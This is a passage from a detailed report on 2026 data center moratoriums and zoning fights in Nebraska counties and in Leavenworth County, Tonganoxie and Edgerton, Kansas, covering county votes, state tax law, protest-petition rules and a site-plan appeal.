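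George Tesar Jr., who cast the only vote against the moratorium, thought the rules would work. He knew of at least three developers considering the county. The commission's caution is understandable under LB 663, since wording such as "where feasible" would let a developer argue that a project complied. In August the county board voted 5 to 0 to pause permits for 12 months (Adams, 2026, *Cass County Board of Commissioners unanimously vote for data center moratorium*).

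Gage County residents worried that LB 663 and LB 1261, the law on private power plants, would together rush decisions. The planning commission recommended an 18-month moratorium in June. On September 16 the county board approved a 12-month one, although it already had an eight-month moratorium in place, according to Sears (2026), in *Gage County approves 12-month data center moratorium*.

### Counties that chose something else

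Lincoln County, around North Platte in west-central Nebraska, rejected a moratorium twice. On June 1 its board unanimously told the planning commission to review all of the county's data center rules, the North Platte Post (2026) reported. A week later the board voted 3 to 2 against a moratorium. Peck (2026), in *Lincoln County Commissioners Reject Data Center Moratorium, Regulatory Review to Continue*, describes a debate about whether the existing rules were good enough.

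Judy Clark, the county's planning and zoning administrator, said she hated LB 663's permit deadlines. But she had no pending applications, and she told the board that it could already set conditions on water, electricity, noise and distance from homes. Commissioner Kent Weems wanted the moratorium because the rules did not separate small data centers from hyperscale ones, and he hoped to learn more before the state's deadlines could force a decision. Clark agreed that the county needed better rules and said her staff would write them whatever the board decided.

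The board refused again on July 13, in front of a large crowd that favored a moratorium or strict rules. By July 16 opponents had started a recall drive against three of the five commissioners. On July 20 the board voted to require public input and its own approval before anyone can build a data center in the county's rural areas, and it ratified the change a week later, according to von Kampen's *County Board shuts down risk of data centers evading permits*. The headline suggests that some projects might previously have avoided case-by-case review. The change gives residents a hearing, but it also brings those projects under LB 663, which does not apply to permitted uses. Madison County made a similar choice in May, when it began requiring a special permit for data centers.

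The board of Lancaster County, which includes Lincoln, considered a 12-month data center moratorium on August 27, then revised the proposal and postponed the vote for two weeks (Stanton, 2026, *Lancaster County Considers Data Center Moratorium*). By September 11, the county had opted for a 13-member task force instead, with recommendations due by the end of the year, Breen reported for the Lincoln Journal Star.

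Commissioner Matt Schulte, who had proposed the moratorium, said the county wanted data centers in the right place and using the right amount of power and water. Adcox (2026) reported in *Lancaster County Data Center Task Force Replaces Proposed Moratorium* that, according to Schulte, the zoning regulations did not provide for data centers, so a developer would need the county to change them first. Someone had already proposed such a change, but the board would not consider it until the task force had finished. For now this works much like a moratorium, but it avoids using that word, which Tenaska warned would put off business. If the county is right about its own code, this approach also avoids LB 663's deadlines.

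Holt County, by contrast, welcomes development and has no rules for data centers. A developer would need only a conditional use permit to begin. If residents later turned against a project, the board would have few written standards to apply.

In July, Pillen issued an executive order that barred new data centers from a state tax incentive program, but he urged Nebraskans not to "overreact" (Reyes, 2026, *Pillen ends data center tax breaks but urges Nebraskans not to 'overreact'*). The order also created a state task force whose job includes making sure that county officials have the tools they need for zoning (Nebraska Governor's Office, *Gov. Pillen Signs Executive Order on Data Centers*). The county officials' association had already started a group to write a permitting toolkit. Ten counties may have little use for the task force or the toolkit because they have no zoning department or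 planning commission and leave the regulation of development to their cities and villages.

### The count in December

Published counts of counties with moratoriums from the summer differ. Nebraska Public Media counted 12 on July 16, and Reyes reported "about a dozen" on July 20. The Kiowa County Press' *Nebraska counties weigh data centers as public power debate grows* counted more than a dozen but included counties that had only advanced a moratorium. Nebraska Public Media's list leaves out Red Willow County, which adopted a 12-month moratorium in September 2025, according to *Nebraska Moratoria*. That moratorium would have ended in September 2026 unless the county extended it.

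No statewide count appears to have been published since September. Adding Cass and Gage to the broadcaster's 12 gives 14 counties in early December 2026, or 15 percent of the state's 93, if none of the pauses has ended. Garfield County's planners had also recommended a moratorium, and Loup County had posted its text, but neither county's final vote is confirmed. Lancaster County's task force had a few weeks left before its deadline, and no recommendations from it appear to be public yet.

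## Leavenworth County and Tonganoxie, Kansas: a 90-day pause and a petition for 18 months

Leavenworth County is northwest of Kansas City, and Tonganoxie, a city of nearly 6,500 people, is in its southern part. On May 13, 2026, the county board voted 3 to 2 to halt data center development on unincorporated land for 90 days. The following Monday, residents asked the city council for an 18-month moratorium (Ledonne, 2026, *Tonganoxie residents submit petition for 18-month moratorium on data centers*).

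The pause and the petition both concerned one project, called Bluestem. The developer had chosen a ranch, launched a website and answered questions from the county board two months before the vote, whereas nobody had confirmed a site in Otoe County. Leavenworth County still had no rules for data centers when its pause expired in August, and the developer appears to have applied within days.

### Project Bluestem

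Cloverleaf Infrastructure, a Houston real estate company that specializes in data center sites, wants to build on Tailgate Ranch, south of Tonganoxie's business park and near an Interstate 70 interchange. Most coverage gives the site's size as about 1,000 acres, but *Tonganoxie group against data center airs concerns* (Linenberger, 2026) describes a data center of more than 500 acres. *Kansas livestock producers, Leavenworth County join movement to restrict data center development* (Kaminski, 2026) gives 1,100 acres for the data center and its power plant combined.

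The power demand is just as unsettled. Lawrence Journal-World's *Leavenworth Co. officials reverse course, slow down on data center* (2026) gives it as 600 MW, misprinted as watts. But Aaron Bilyeu, Cloverleaf's chief development officer, had told the newspaper in April that the site could need up to 1,200 MW, and that the company would not know until it had confirmed the figure with the utility. The higher figure is one and a half times the summer peak demand of Lincoln, Nebraska. It fits the land better, because a 1,200 MW campus on 1,100 acres would use about 0.9 acres per megawatt, which is typical of recent projects. A 600 MW campus would use 1.8, which is high.

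Little is public about the power plant. In March, opponents were worried about HB 2664, a bill to let data centers generate their own electricity on site and off the grid. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Data Centers* (2026) does not list a data center law under that number. It does list SB 92, a 2026 law on facilities that use large amounts of electricity, which may cover part of the same subject.

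Cloverleaf would not tell the county board which technology company would use the site. Ledonne reported that Cloverleaf works with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, but none of them is known to have committed to Bluestem. Cloverleaf promotes the project as a source of construction jobs and tax revenue. It also says it would use closed-loop cooling and pay for any power or transmission upgrades.

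### SB 98: the tax exemption

Kansas began offering a large tax break for data centers less than a year before the dispute. SB 98, which became law on July 1, 2025, exempts large data centers from state and local sales and use taxes for 20 years, according to Sedgwick County (2026). A use tax applies to goods that a company buys in another state and brings into Kansas, so without the exemption a data center would owe tax even on servers bought elsewhere.

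At the state's 6.5 percent sales tax rate, the exemption would save a company $65 million on $1 billion of equipment, not counting local sales taxes. Data centers replace their servers every few years, so a 20-year term could cover several rounds of purchases.

Only "qualified" data centers can claim the sales tax exemption, so a company must meet minimum requirements for investment and hiring. The campaign of Ty Masterson, the state senate president and a candidate for governor, called SB 98 one of the "most restrictive data center bills in the country," according to KCUR's *To stop a massive data center from moving in* (2026). The law leaves zoning to local governments, so a county can refuse a project that the state wants to attract. If the county approves one, it gives up local sales tax on the equipment.

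Mike Stieben, a county board member who opposed the incentive, said data centers would not have come to Tonganoxie or Kansas without SB 98. That claim is too broad, since the state had at least 37 data centers by June 2026 and some surely predate the law. His case is stronger for Bluestem because, by his account, Cloverleaf agreed in March that the law had been critical to its decision to consider Kansas at all. Kansas was the latest of 38 states to offer an incentive, so a developer that did not get one there could look in many other states.

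### The March 18 work session

The county board first questioned Cloverleaf at a six-hour, standing-room-only work session on March 18. *Commissioner discusses data center work session* (Stieben, 2026) lists the other participants as officials from the state commerce department and the state utility regulator, an executive of the electric utility Evergy, and Zach Pistora of the Sierra Club. The county invited Tonganoxie's city officials, but none attended.

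Cloverleaf said it wanted openness and did not ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. It then declined to name its customer or discuss its profit margins, which Stieben thought exposed an "illusion of transparency." Cloverleaf may have had ordinary commercial reasons, since developers often have to keep a customer's name confidential or have not yet signed a customer. The board would still have to judge a project without knowing who would run it.

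Stieben was also annoyed with state legislators who had known about the project and, he said, had not told residents or other local leaders. He told a television reporter that the proposal was "well beyond its preliminary phases," while Cloverleaf called it conceptual on the project's website and noted that the company had filed nothing with the county.

After the session, Stieben called for a moratorium. He wanted time to study electric rates, water supplies and the effect on the area's rural character, and he wanted board members to visit working data centers and hear from the towns around them. He wrote that most of the testimony had come from developers and promoters.

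Opponents organized as Citizens Against Bluestem. About 150 people came to the group's first meeting on April 26, where Stieben and Pistora both spoke.

### The first moratorium

KSHB 41, a Kansas City television station, reported the 3–2 vote on May 13. Rebecca Davis, an organizer of Citizens Against Bluestem, told the station that the moratorium was about "being informed and having regulations in place" and did not commit anyone to supporting or opposing the project.

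Kansas has no data center statute with a procedure for adopting a pause, so counties rely on general powers. For its moratorium, Kingman County cited Kansas Statutes Annotated (K.S.A.) 12-741, which authorizes cities and counties to adopt planning and zoning rules, and K.S.A. 19-101, which sets out a county's basic powers. Leavenworth County could have relied on the same sections.

Ninety days is a short time for a county to write its first zoning rules for data centers. At a meeting on June 10, board members discussed their limited local expertise and whether to hold an advisory election, a nonbinding vote by residents on the project. They left the moratorium unchanged, with an expiration date of August 10, according to Govly's *BOCC Meeting for June 10, 2026* (2026). Govly tracks government contracts and posts short, apparently automated summaries of public meetings, so its details may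 be unreliable.

### The extension fails

On August 5, five days before the moratorium ran out, Stieben proposed extending it through January 31, 2027. Mike Smith seconded the motion. Vanessa Reid, Willie Dove and Jeff Culbertson voted against it, and it failed 3 to 2.

Stieben and Smith based their case on the board's coming turnover. They and Culbertson had not sought another term, so three of the five seats would change hands in mid-January. Stieben did not want a lame-duck board to decide on a project that its successors would have to live with. He had little to gain personally, because he would leave the board before the extension ended.

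Linenberger (2026), in *Leavenworth County Commission lifts moratorium on data center by 3-2 vote*, does not explain the majority's vote beyond reporting that the three preferred to let the moratorium end before the new members arrived. They could reasonably have pointed out that the county did not need a moratorium to stop Bluestem, because a data center there would need a special use permit.

The county had not yet written any data center standards that it could base a refusal on. Residents at the meeting asked for more time to study noise, air pollution, water use and health effects. Board members also discussed who would pay for legal advice on the project, and Govly's *BOCC Meeting for August 5, 2026* (2026) mentions concerns about conflicts of interest.

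A week later, on August 12, Stieben asked the board to take up a moratorium again. This time his motion passed 4 to 1, with Reid opposed. Culbertson said he was open to another vote because Reid had taken part in the first one remotely, and Dove agreed. The vote put the subject back on the board's agenda but did not restore the moratorium, which had expired two days earlier.

### The planning commission sends back the draft rules

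That evening, the county planning commission met to consider draft regulations for data centers. Around 100 opponents filled the room, the hallway and an overflow room. Many thought the draft was too weak on noise, water and health. Mark Elstos, whose family has owned land next to the site for generations, told the commission that data centers are necessary but that he did not want to live beside one.

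The commission voted 8 to 1 to delay a recommendation until it had met with the county board, before its September 9 meeting. "We heard you," said Marcus Majure, who voted for the delay.

Andrew Gribble cast the only vote against the delay. He warned that the county now had neither a moratorium nor data center rules, so someone could apply and go straight into the special use process. Chairman Jeff Spink replied that the commission could table an application until the rules were ready. Gribble's point was stronger, because tabling an application would not necessarily bring it under the new rules.

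Approving the draft that night might not have helped much either, because the county board would still have had to adopt it. Extending the moratorium on August 5 would have been the surer protection.

Steve Skeet, a member of the planning commission, had written on social media that "MOST if not ALL" of its members were against the data center. Reid told the commission that such a statement could expose the county to a lawsuit if an application came before it. Skeet told KCUR that he would listen to everyone regardless of his own opinion. Even opponents of Bluestem had reason to share Reid's concern, because a developer could use the post to argue that the planners had made up their minds before hearing any evidence.

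### An application arrives

Nobody had applied to build a data center in the county by August 12. The board took up the moratorium again on August 19 but tabled the resolution because the project had already been submitted, according to Govly's *LV COUNTY KS 2026-08-19* (2026). Govly's separate summary of the meeting, *BOCC Meeting for August 19, 2026* (2026), also refers to an existing application. Cloverleaf therefore seems to have filed between August 12 and August 19, soon after the first moratorium lapsed.

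The board asked its planning and zoning director to explain planned unit development zoning, in which a developer submits a plan for a whole tract and the county rezones the land for that plan. This suits a project with several large buildings and a power plant better than a single-use permit would. The county can also refuse the rezoning, whereas in Edgerton, in the next county south, the zoning already allowed a data center.

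Members also reviewed a study estimating the gross property and sales tax revenue from Bluestem. Cloverleaf paid for it, although one of the summaries says the county commissioned it. Both could be true, since local governments often have a developer pay for a consultant. Critics at the meeting noted that the study did not subtract the cost of roads and public services or account for tax incentives. Leaving out the incentives could make a large difference to the sales tax estimate, because SB 98 exempts data centers from that tax.

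At the same meeting the board considered hiring engineers to plan road improvements near the site, also at Cloverleaf's expense. Govly describes the work as resurfacing and better turning lanes. Residents again asked for a moratorium and independent studies.

### The second moratorium

The county adopted another moratorium about three weeks after the first one ended. Richmeier (2026) reported on September 3, in *County imposes new data center moratorium*, that the board had halted new data center applications and also approved a moratorium on battery energy storage. The board normally meets on Wednesdays, so it probably voted on September 2.

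The second moratorium's end date is unclear. In August, Stieben wanted a pause to last until the new board took office, and his first proposal ran through January 31, so the moratorium may well end around then.

The moratorium almost certainly does not apply to Bluestem. A halt on new applications would not cover one the county had received in August, and the county later scheduled a zoning hearing for the project in December. The moratorium could still stop a second developer from applying while the county finished its rules.

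### A thousand people at the fairgrounds

Two weeks later, on September 16, the board held a forum on Bluestem at the county fairgrounds near Tonganoxie. More than 1,000 people signed in, and Gamboa (2026) put the turnout at 1,100 in *1,100 turn out at meeting Wednesday against Project Bluestem data center proposal*. That would be about one person for every six residents of Tonganoxie, although some surely came from elsewhere in the county. The building had 200 chairs and standing room for 550, so many people had to stay outside.

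About 65 people spoke over nearly three hours, most of them against the project. They talked about noise, energy, water, property values and heat, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *More than 1,000 people attend Tonganoxie meeting to oppose proposed data center* (2026). Stieben, Reid and Culbertson attended, while Dove and Smith did not. The three who attended said they shared several of the residents' concerns and promised more research, but they did not oppose Bluestem. They may have been partly cautious for legal reasons, given Reid's warning to the planning commission a month earlier.

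The newspaper wrote that the county had let its moratorium expire. This seems to contradict the report of a new one on September 3, but the newspaper was probably referring to the first moratorium. The difference hardly mattered for Bluestem, which was by then in the early stages of the county's application process.

Opponents continued their campaign with an October 4 rally in Tonganoxie that drew about 150 people, according to *'We're going to win this'* (Gamboa, 2026).

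### Rules at last, but not for Bluestem

The county board approved its data center regulations on December 2, after an hour of public testimony and another hour of discussion. This was 203 days after the first moratorium began, more than twice the 90 days the board had allowed.

The regulations create a new zoning district for data centers, cap their noise and add requirements for power plants. They also require a decommissioning plan. At the end of a data center's life, its owner must remove aboveground equipment and materials and restore the site to its original environment, although roads and some built-in infrastructure may stay. Reid, who had voted against extending the moratorium, said she had wanted decommissioning rules from the start. Stieben called the regulations progress but saw room for improvement.

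The rules do not apply retroactively. Cloverleaf can follow them voluntarily, and it might have good reason to, since a board that has just set a noise limit will probably ask why a developer will not meet it. The board could also negotiate similar terms as part of a planned unit development, but it would have to bargain for protections it could have required if the rules had been in place by early August.

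Kaminski reported that the planning commission would hold a zoning hearing on the Bluestem land the following week, the week of December 7.

### How many votes Bluestem needs

The planning commission's recommendation does not bind the county board, former state legislator Jim Karleskint told KCUR. But under K.S.A. 12-757, the state's rezoning statute, the number of votes the five-member board needs to approve a project depends on that recommendation and on whether enough neighboring landowners protest.

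| Situation | Votes needed to approve |
|---|---|
| The planning commission recommends approval | 3 of 5 |
| The planning commission recommends denial, and the board overrides it at once | 4 of 5 |
| The planning commission recommends denial, and the board sends the matter back for another look before voting | 3 of 5 |
| Neighboring landowners file a valid protest petition | 4 of 5 |

If the owners of 20 percent of the land around the site sign a protest petition, the board can approve the project only by a three-fourths vote, which requires four of its five members. Signers have 14 days after the planning commission's hearing ends to file the petition with the county clerk.

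The petition's success depends on how much land the signers own rather than how many people sign. For a rezoning in an unincorporated area, the land that counts normally extends 1,000 feet from the site. If the Bluestem site were a square of 1,000 acres, a mile and a quarter on each side, the strip around it would contain about 680 acres, and the owners of 136 of those acres could force the higher vote. A single farm might be enough. Hundreds of signatures from Tonganoxie residents would make no difference unless the signers owned land inside the strip.

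A valid protest petition would let any two board members block Bluestem. Reid and Dove are the only current members who will still be on the board after mid-January, when the winners of the November election take the other three seats. One of those winners may be Reynolds, who won a commission race in the August primary, according to The Mirror's *Neelly, Stieben in tight race again; Reynolds wins commission race* (2026). If Reid and Dove both supported the project, which neither has promised to do, it would need the vote of one new member, or two if there were a valid petition.

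In early December, the outgoing board could still make the lame-duck decision that Stieben had tried to prevent in August. If the planning commission finished its hearing on December 9, the protest period would end on December 23, about three weeks before the new members were due. But the commission could easily take longer, especially with a large crowd waiting to speak.

### The Tonganoxie petition

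Citizens Against Bluestem also petitioned the city of Tonganoxie to withhold any services from such a data center for 18 months. Davis announced the petition at the group's first meeting. It needed signatures from 300 registered voters living inside the city limits. The group gave it to the city council on May 18 with "hundreds" of signatures, Ledonne reported. No exact count appears to be public.

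The services were the important part of the petition, though news reports often called it a petition for a moratorium on data centers. The ranch lies outside the city, so Tonganoxie could not stop the project through zoning, but it could refuse to sell services the project might need. The state's research department lists three ways for a data center in Kansas to get water: buy it from a city utility, apply for a new water right where water is plentiful, or buy rights from another user. A refusal by Tonganoxie would rule out the first option unless another city could supply the site. The other two could take longer or cost more.

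A service ban would probably have made Cloverleaf's project slower and more expensive but not impossible, though the size of the effect is uncertain. With closed-loop cooling, a well or a purchased water right might supply enough water. The city does not control the electricity, which Cloverleaf would get from a utility or its own plant.

The city could gain zoning control by annexing the ranch. Annexation could help Cloverleaf if the council liked the project, because the company would deal with the city instead of the county. As Linenberger described it, the petition dealt only with services.

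Whether the council had to act depends on the kind of petition. A council may ignore an ordinary petition. Under K.S.A. 12-3013, however, residents can use an initiative petition to propose a city ordinance, and if enough of them sign, the council must either pass it unchanged within 20 days of the clerk's certification or put it to a public vote. In a city of Tonganoxie's size, the threshold is 40 percent of the number of people who voted in the last regular city election. A requirement of 300 signatures would match a turnout of about 750, which is believable for a local election in a small city, so the organizers may have had this law in mind.

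Even with enough signatures, the petition could have faced a legal challenge. The initiative law does not cover administrative ordinances, which carry out existing policy or manage a city's everyday business. The city could have argued that deciding who gets water and sewer service is part of running a utility. Davis's group could have answered that refusing to serve a whole class of customers for 18 months is a new policy, which voters may decide. Kansas courts decide such questions case by case, and either side might have won.

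There appears to be no public record that the council adopted the pause, rejected it or called an election. If the clerk had certified the petition as an initiative, the council would have had to act by the summer. Its apparent inaction suggests that the petition did not qualify or was only a request. In November, voters in Americus, El Dorado, Emporia and Ottawa, but not Tonganoxie, approved ballot measures that temporarily ban data centers in some form.

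Kara Lowe, who heads the KC Tech Council, a Kansas City industry group, thought pauses like the one Davis wanted were a mistake. She accepted that not every project deserves to be built and that communities have a right to ask hard questions. But she argued that local refusals could together slow the country's technology industry, and that the projects "will need to go somewhere." Davis answered that Tonganoxie should not have to be a guinea pig. They were partly addressing different questions, since Lowe's argument supports building data centers somewhere in the United States but gives no particular reason to put this one on Tailgate Ranch.

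### A new governor who wants a statewide pause

Data centers were also a key dividing line in the race for governor, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Republican backed by pro-data center group loses tight governor race*. Democratic state senator Cindy Holscher and her Republican opponent, Ty Masterson, both voted for SB 98 in 2025. Holscher later changed her mind and promised a statewide pause on new data centers. Masterson stood by his vote and opposed a statewide moratorium, though he promised stronger safeguards for communities that host data centers.

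Holscher won the November 3 election by about 0.6 percent, or fewer than 8,000 votes, according to Kansas News Service's *Democrat Cindy Holscher is the next Kansas governor* (2026). Almost any issue could have decided a race that close. But Democrats did well across the country, and *It's official* (Hanna, 2026) reported that the same favorable conditions helped the party win a US Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. The result is therefore weak evidence that voters chose Holscher because of data centers.

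A statewide moratorium would probably need a new law, and Republicans still control both chambers of the Legislature. Masterson remains the Senate's top Republican. Republicans have lost their supermajority, however, so they should not be able to override Holscher on their own if she vetoes new incentives. Repealing SB 98 would be harder, and when KCUR asked whether Holscher would try, her campaign gave no clear answer.

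The Kansas Livestock Association, which represents about 5,600 producers, adopted a policy in November that some Republicans may find easier to support. The policy calls for protecting the property rights of landowners next to data centers, enforcing state water law and requiring developers to set aside enough money to restore the land. The association was trying to satisfy both members who hope to sell land to developers and members who worry about having a data center next door.

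Holscher takes office in January, around the same time as Leavenworth County's new board members. She has promised to halt new projects, but has not made clear whether the halt would cover a project like Bluestem, which already has an application on file.

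## Edgerton, Kansas: a tabled project that zoning already allowed

Edgerton is a small city in southern Johnson County, Kansas. On May 12, 2026, the day before Leavenworth County adopted its first moratorium, Edgerton's planning commission postponed a decision on turning a warehouse into a data center. Unlike Project Bluestem, the warehouse already had the zoning it needed, so the planners could only check the site plan against written standards. They denied the plan in June over the location of its fuel tanks, and the city council overturned the denial in July.

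### The warehouse at Logistics Park

The developer, DAMAC Digital, is part of the Dubai-based DAMAC Group and does not yet operate any data centers in the United States. It owns a 378,038-square-foot warehouse, built in 2016, at Logistics Park Kansas City, an industrial park near a rail freight terminal. The plan keeps the warehouse and adds less than 5,000 square feet of new buildings, plus an electrical substation and a switching station. Sixty diesel backup generators would stand outside in four groups of 15, behind walls up to 35 feet high, according to the City of Edgerton's *Edgerton Planning Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026).

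Sources disagree about the cost. DAMAC told the planning commission it would invest $700 million, according to the City of Edgerton's *Planning Commission June 9, 2026 Minutes* (2026), and Ledonne's *Data center proposal rejected in Edgerton, Kansas, following community pushback* gives the same figure. Ingram's (2026), a Kansas City business magazine, and the Johnson County Post's *Edgerton denies Logistics Park data center proposal, as city weighs broader moratorium* (2026) gave $860 million. Nobody has publicly explained the gap. The company expected the project to create about 500 construction jobs and 15 to 30 permanent ones.

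Beth Linn, the city administrator, told Ledonne that the project was not hyperscale. Her claim is hard to check because DAMAC had not disclosed the project's power demand. At the usual 0.5 to 1.5 acres per megawatt, a 54-acre site would suit a data center of roughly 36 to 108 MW, so the project might just reach the 100 MW threshold for hyperscale.

### A data center counts as a warehouse

The property is in the city's Logistics Park zoning district. DAMAC's lawyers wrote that the district explicitly permits data centers. The city's staff report instead classified the project under "Warehousing/Distribution centers," a permitted use in the district that also covers trucking and storage. On April 3, 2025, more than a year before the hearing, the city confirmed in writing that a data center could go in the district without a rezoning or a conditional use permit.

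Carrie Schmidt, who lives in neighboring Gardner but within a mile of the warehouse, objected that cities were forcing data centers into categories written long before anyone imagined such buildings. Her complaint is fair, since a warehouse does not normally need 60 generators. But the city had already interpreted its code, and DAMAC had bought a building that fit the interpretation.

The planning commission, not the city council, decides site plans in Edgerton. The code gives it eight standards to consider:

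1. whether the site can hold the project
2. utilities
3. stormwater
4. traffic circulation
5. good land planning and site engineering
6. architecture
7. landscaping and screening
8. consistency with the comprehensive plan and "other adopted City policies"

None of them sets a noise limit or mentions public opposition, although the code requires a public hearing on a site plan.

### May 12: the search for a reason

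With one of its five members absent, the commission first voted 4–0 to approve a preliminary plat, a map that combined DAMAC's three parcels into one lot. The site plan took much longer. Over the two hearings, 15 people spoke against the project and two in favor, according to the Johnson County Post's *Residents say ‘just deny’ latest data center plan*.

Kelly Johnson, a Gardner council member speaking for herself, argued that industrial zoning should not automatically justify every industrial use, particularly when the long-term effects are uncertain. City Attorney Todd Luckman told the commission that a city publishes its rules so that applicants know what is required, and that it should not add requirements after they apply. Johnson's argument is a good reason to change a zoning code, but the commission could not do that on its own. Staff told residents that only the council could adopt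 a moratorium.

Commissioner Adam Draskovich asked how loud the generators would be. DAMAC's representatives had no figures but said they would comply with the code. The City of Edgerton's *Planning Commission May 12, 2026 Minutes* (2026) record what the commission tried next:

- Draskovich moved to deny the plan because of noise. He withdrew the motion after Luckman said it relied on zoning rules that were not among the eight standards.
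- Jeremy Little moved to table the plan until DAMAC supplied decibel readings. The chair, Tina Mathos, ruled the motion out of order because it did not cite a standard either.
- Ray Soemer moved to approve the plan, saying the commission had no legal basis to deny or table it. The vote was 2–2, so the motion failed.

Luckman then suggested that the fifth standard, on good site engineering, might be broad enough to let the members request information about the generators. Draskovich moved to table the plan on that basis, and all four agreed. Luckman reminded them that they would only be gathering information, because the code had no noise limit.

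### June 9: the fuel tanks

DAMAC returned with a sound study by an engineering firm. It modeled a peak summer day, with the cooling equipment running throughout.

| Situation | At the nearest home, about 1,500 feet away | At the property line |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment only | 46 decibels | 55 decibels |
| Monthly test, four generators at a time | 47 decibels | 65 decibels |
| Annual test at full load | 51 decibels | under 70 decibels |

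In May, Draskovich had pointed to the city's noise limits for some conditional uses, such as rock crushing, which were 60 decibels at neighboring homes and 70 at neighboring businesses. DAMAC's figures would meet both limits if the city measured at the nearest house. If it measured at the boundary, the generator tests could exceed 60 decibels on the west side, where the neighboring land is zoned rural residential. These limits could not decide the application, because they did not apply to a permitted use.

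The company also offered to test its generators only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. on weekdays. Linn encouraged the commission to make this a condition of approval.

Draskovich instead asked whether the generators would be above ground. Chelsea Kulhanek of DAMAC said they would. Each generator had a diesel tank built into its base, and the zoning code requires exterior fuel tanks to be underground. Draskovich moved to deny the plan for that reason. DAMAC asked for a five-minute recess, then came back and promised to put the tanks underground.

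Luckman said the motion again had to cite one of the eight standards, so Draskovich amended it to cite the eighth, which covers the comprehensive plan and other city policies. The commission denied the plan 3–2, with Mathos and Soemer opposed. The Johnson County Post reported that the denial was based on the fifth standard, but the official minutes cite the eighth. The difference mattered on appeal because DAMAC could argue that a rule about fuel tanks was not a "policy."

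The commission could have solved the tank problem by accepting DAMAC's promise as a condition. It refused, so some members probably wanted to stop the data center and had found the only rule they could use to do it. The rule was real, though, and city staff had missed it.

### June 11: a moratorium for the next applicant

Two days later the city council voted 3 to 2 to reject a six-month moratorium. Josh Lewis moved to deny it as soon as Luckman explained its wording, and the council voted without debate. The Johnson County Post's *Johnson County residents wanted pause on data centers* reports that Deb Lebakken, who had asked for the measure, said she still lacked answers about the environment. She also said she was extremely disappointed that members could not discuss it openly.

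James Oltman, who leads the economic development partnership Elevate Edgerton, argued that a pause would create uncertainty for owners and businesses that had relied on the city's zoning. His argument applied well to DAMAC but was weaker for companies that had not yet bought anything in the city, since they would have known about the pause before investing.

The moratorium would have barred new applications for facilities used mainly as data centers. Mayor Don Roberts had said beforehand that DAMAC's existing application would stand, according to the Johnson County Post's *As data centers eye southern JoCo, push for Gardner moratorium fizzles*. The commission denied that application, and DAMAC appealed on June 10. The council would have had to hear the appeal even under a moratorium.

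A moratorium could still have made DAMAC's position worse. After the denial, staff told the company it could submit a new site plan, and by July 9 it had submitted one with the tanks underground. A ban on new applications would probably have blocked this plan, leaving the appeal as DAMAC's only quick way forward. The project also needed a final plat before improvements could begin. If the moratorium covered plats and DAMAC had not yet applied for one, the city could have delayed the work until about December 11, even after approving the site plan.

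Kansas law might have allowed the council to write a moratorium that also halted pending applications, as Montgomery County, Maryland, did. Under K.S.A. 12-764, a developer's right to a nonresidential use is protected from later rule changes only after the developer has every required permit and has completed a substantial amount of construction. DAMAC had done neither. It would probably have sued, though, and a court might have disapproved of a city changing its rules mid-review.

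The easiest time to adopt a moratorium would have been before DAMAC applied. In April 2025, the city had confirmed that its code allowed data centers, and by March 2026 its staff were working on a full rewrite of the code. A pause at that point could have given them time to add a noise limit or require a conditional use permit.

### July 16: the appeal

The council heard DAMAC's appeal much as a court would. It took no public comment. According to the City of Edgerton's *Edgerton Special City Council Meeting Agenda* (2026), members were not to consider noise, water pollution or their own preferences, and were to decide only whether the commission's denial was legal and reasonable. A denial was legal if it followed the city's code and state law, and unreasonable only if it was so arbitrary that it fell "outside the realm of fair debate."

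That test favored the planning commission, because the council might have to uphold a denial it disagreed with. In its written case for the commission, the city argued that the plan had not met the code and that the planners did not have to accept a last-minute fix. It also warned that approving a plan with above-ground tanks could prevent the city from enforcing its rule later. Courts sometimes hold a city to an approval that a developer has relied on.

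DAMAC's lawyer, Charles Renner, replied that the company had to follow the tank rule whatever the plan showed. City staff agreed and said their report on the application included a general notice to comply with all city codes. Renner also pointed out that the city had dealt with other problems without denying the plan. For example, the substation's lighting did not meet the code, so staff recommended approval on the condition that DAMAC correct it.

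DAMAC also argued from the wording of the eighth standard. For rezonings and conditional use permits, Edgerton's code lists ordinances, policies and the city code as separate things for officials to consider. For site plans, it mentions only the comprehensive plan and "policies." Renner argued that the fuel tank rule was part of the code and therefore not a policy.

This reading is sensible, but DAMAC went too far in arguing that the tanks' location was only a building permit matter. The tank rule requires the final site plan to show underground tanks, so the commission had good reason to look for them there.

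The company's account of the facts was weaker. Renner told the council that the application had clearly put the tanks below ground and that the planners had "found a problem that did not exist," as quoted in the Johnson County Post's *Edgerton approves data center over planning commission’s rejection and residents’ objections*. Yet Kulhanek had told the planners in June that the tanks would be relocated underground, which suggests an earlier plan had put them elsewhere. Luckman reminded the council of what the commission had heard and said this made it hard to call the denial unreasonable.

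The council met privately for about 20 minutes and then voted 4–0 to approve the appeal, with Ron Conus absent. Lewis's motion relied on DAMAC's commitment to follow the zoning and building codes. According to the City of Edgerton's *Minutes of City Council Special Session* (2026), the motion included no finding that the denial had been illegal or unreasonable, even though that was the question before the council. Lebakken, who had voted for the moratorium, said she did not like the result but would follow the laws the city had established.

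Upholding the denial would probably have gained opponents little time. DAMAC had already filed its second site plan, and the planners would have needed a new reason to reject it. The company withdrew that plan after winning the appeal.

The denial may have left residents with less protection. Lewis's motion did not mention DAMAC's offer to restrict the hours of generator testing. If the commission had approved the plan with the condition that Linn wanted, the city could have enforced those hours, but it is unclear whether it can now.

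### Gardner: no incentives and no moratorium

Gardner, the next city to the east, lost a larger data center proposal without adopting a moratorium. Beale Infrastructure, a California company, wanted to build on 300 acres there. About 100 people came to a city council meeting in early May, and more than 30 spoke against the project. Beale withdrew two days later. The city said it withdrew because Gardner would not grant it any incentives, according to High Plains Public Radio's *In Kansas, Gardner data center plan withdrawn by company after resident opposition*.

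Refusing an incentive is legally much easier than refusing a permit. Edgerton had to connect its denial to a written standard and defend it on appeal, whereas Gardner could decline to offer public money. But Gardner's refusal may not have been Beale's only reason for leaving. In its statement, Beale thanked residents and city leaders for their input and did not mention incentives. The company still needed a planning commission review and possibly a council vote in June, and it could see how many people opposed the project. It was also about to start building a $3.1 billion data center in nearby De Soto.

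Gardner's approach would probably not have worked in Edgerton. DAMAC already owned the warehouse and did not need the council to approve the use. The property had a 10-year tax abatement that was due to end in 2027, and Linn said DAMAC would pay full property tax from 2028. DAMAC is not known to have requested a new local incentive that the city could refuse. A city also cannot withhold the state sales tax exemption under SB 98 from a company that qualifies for it.

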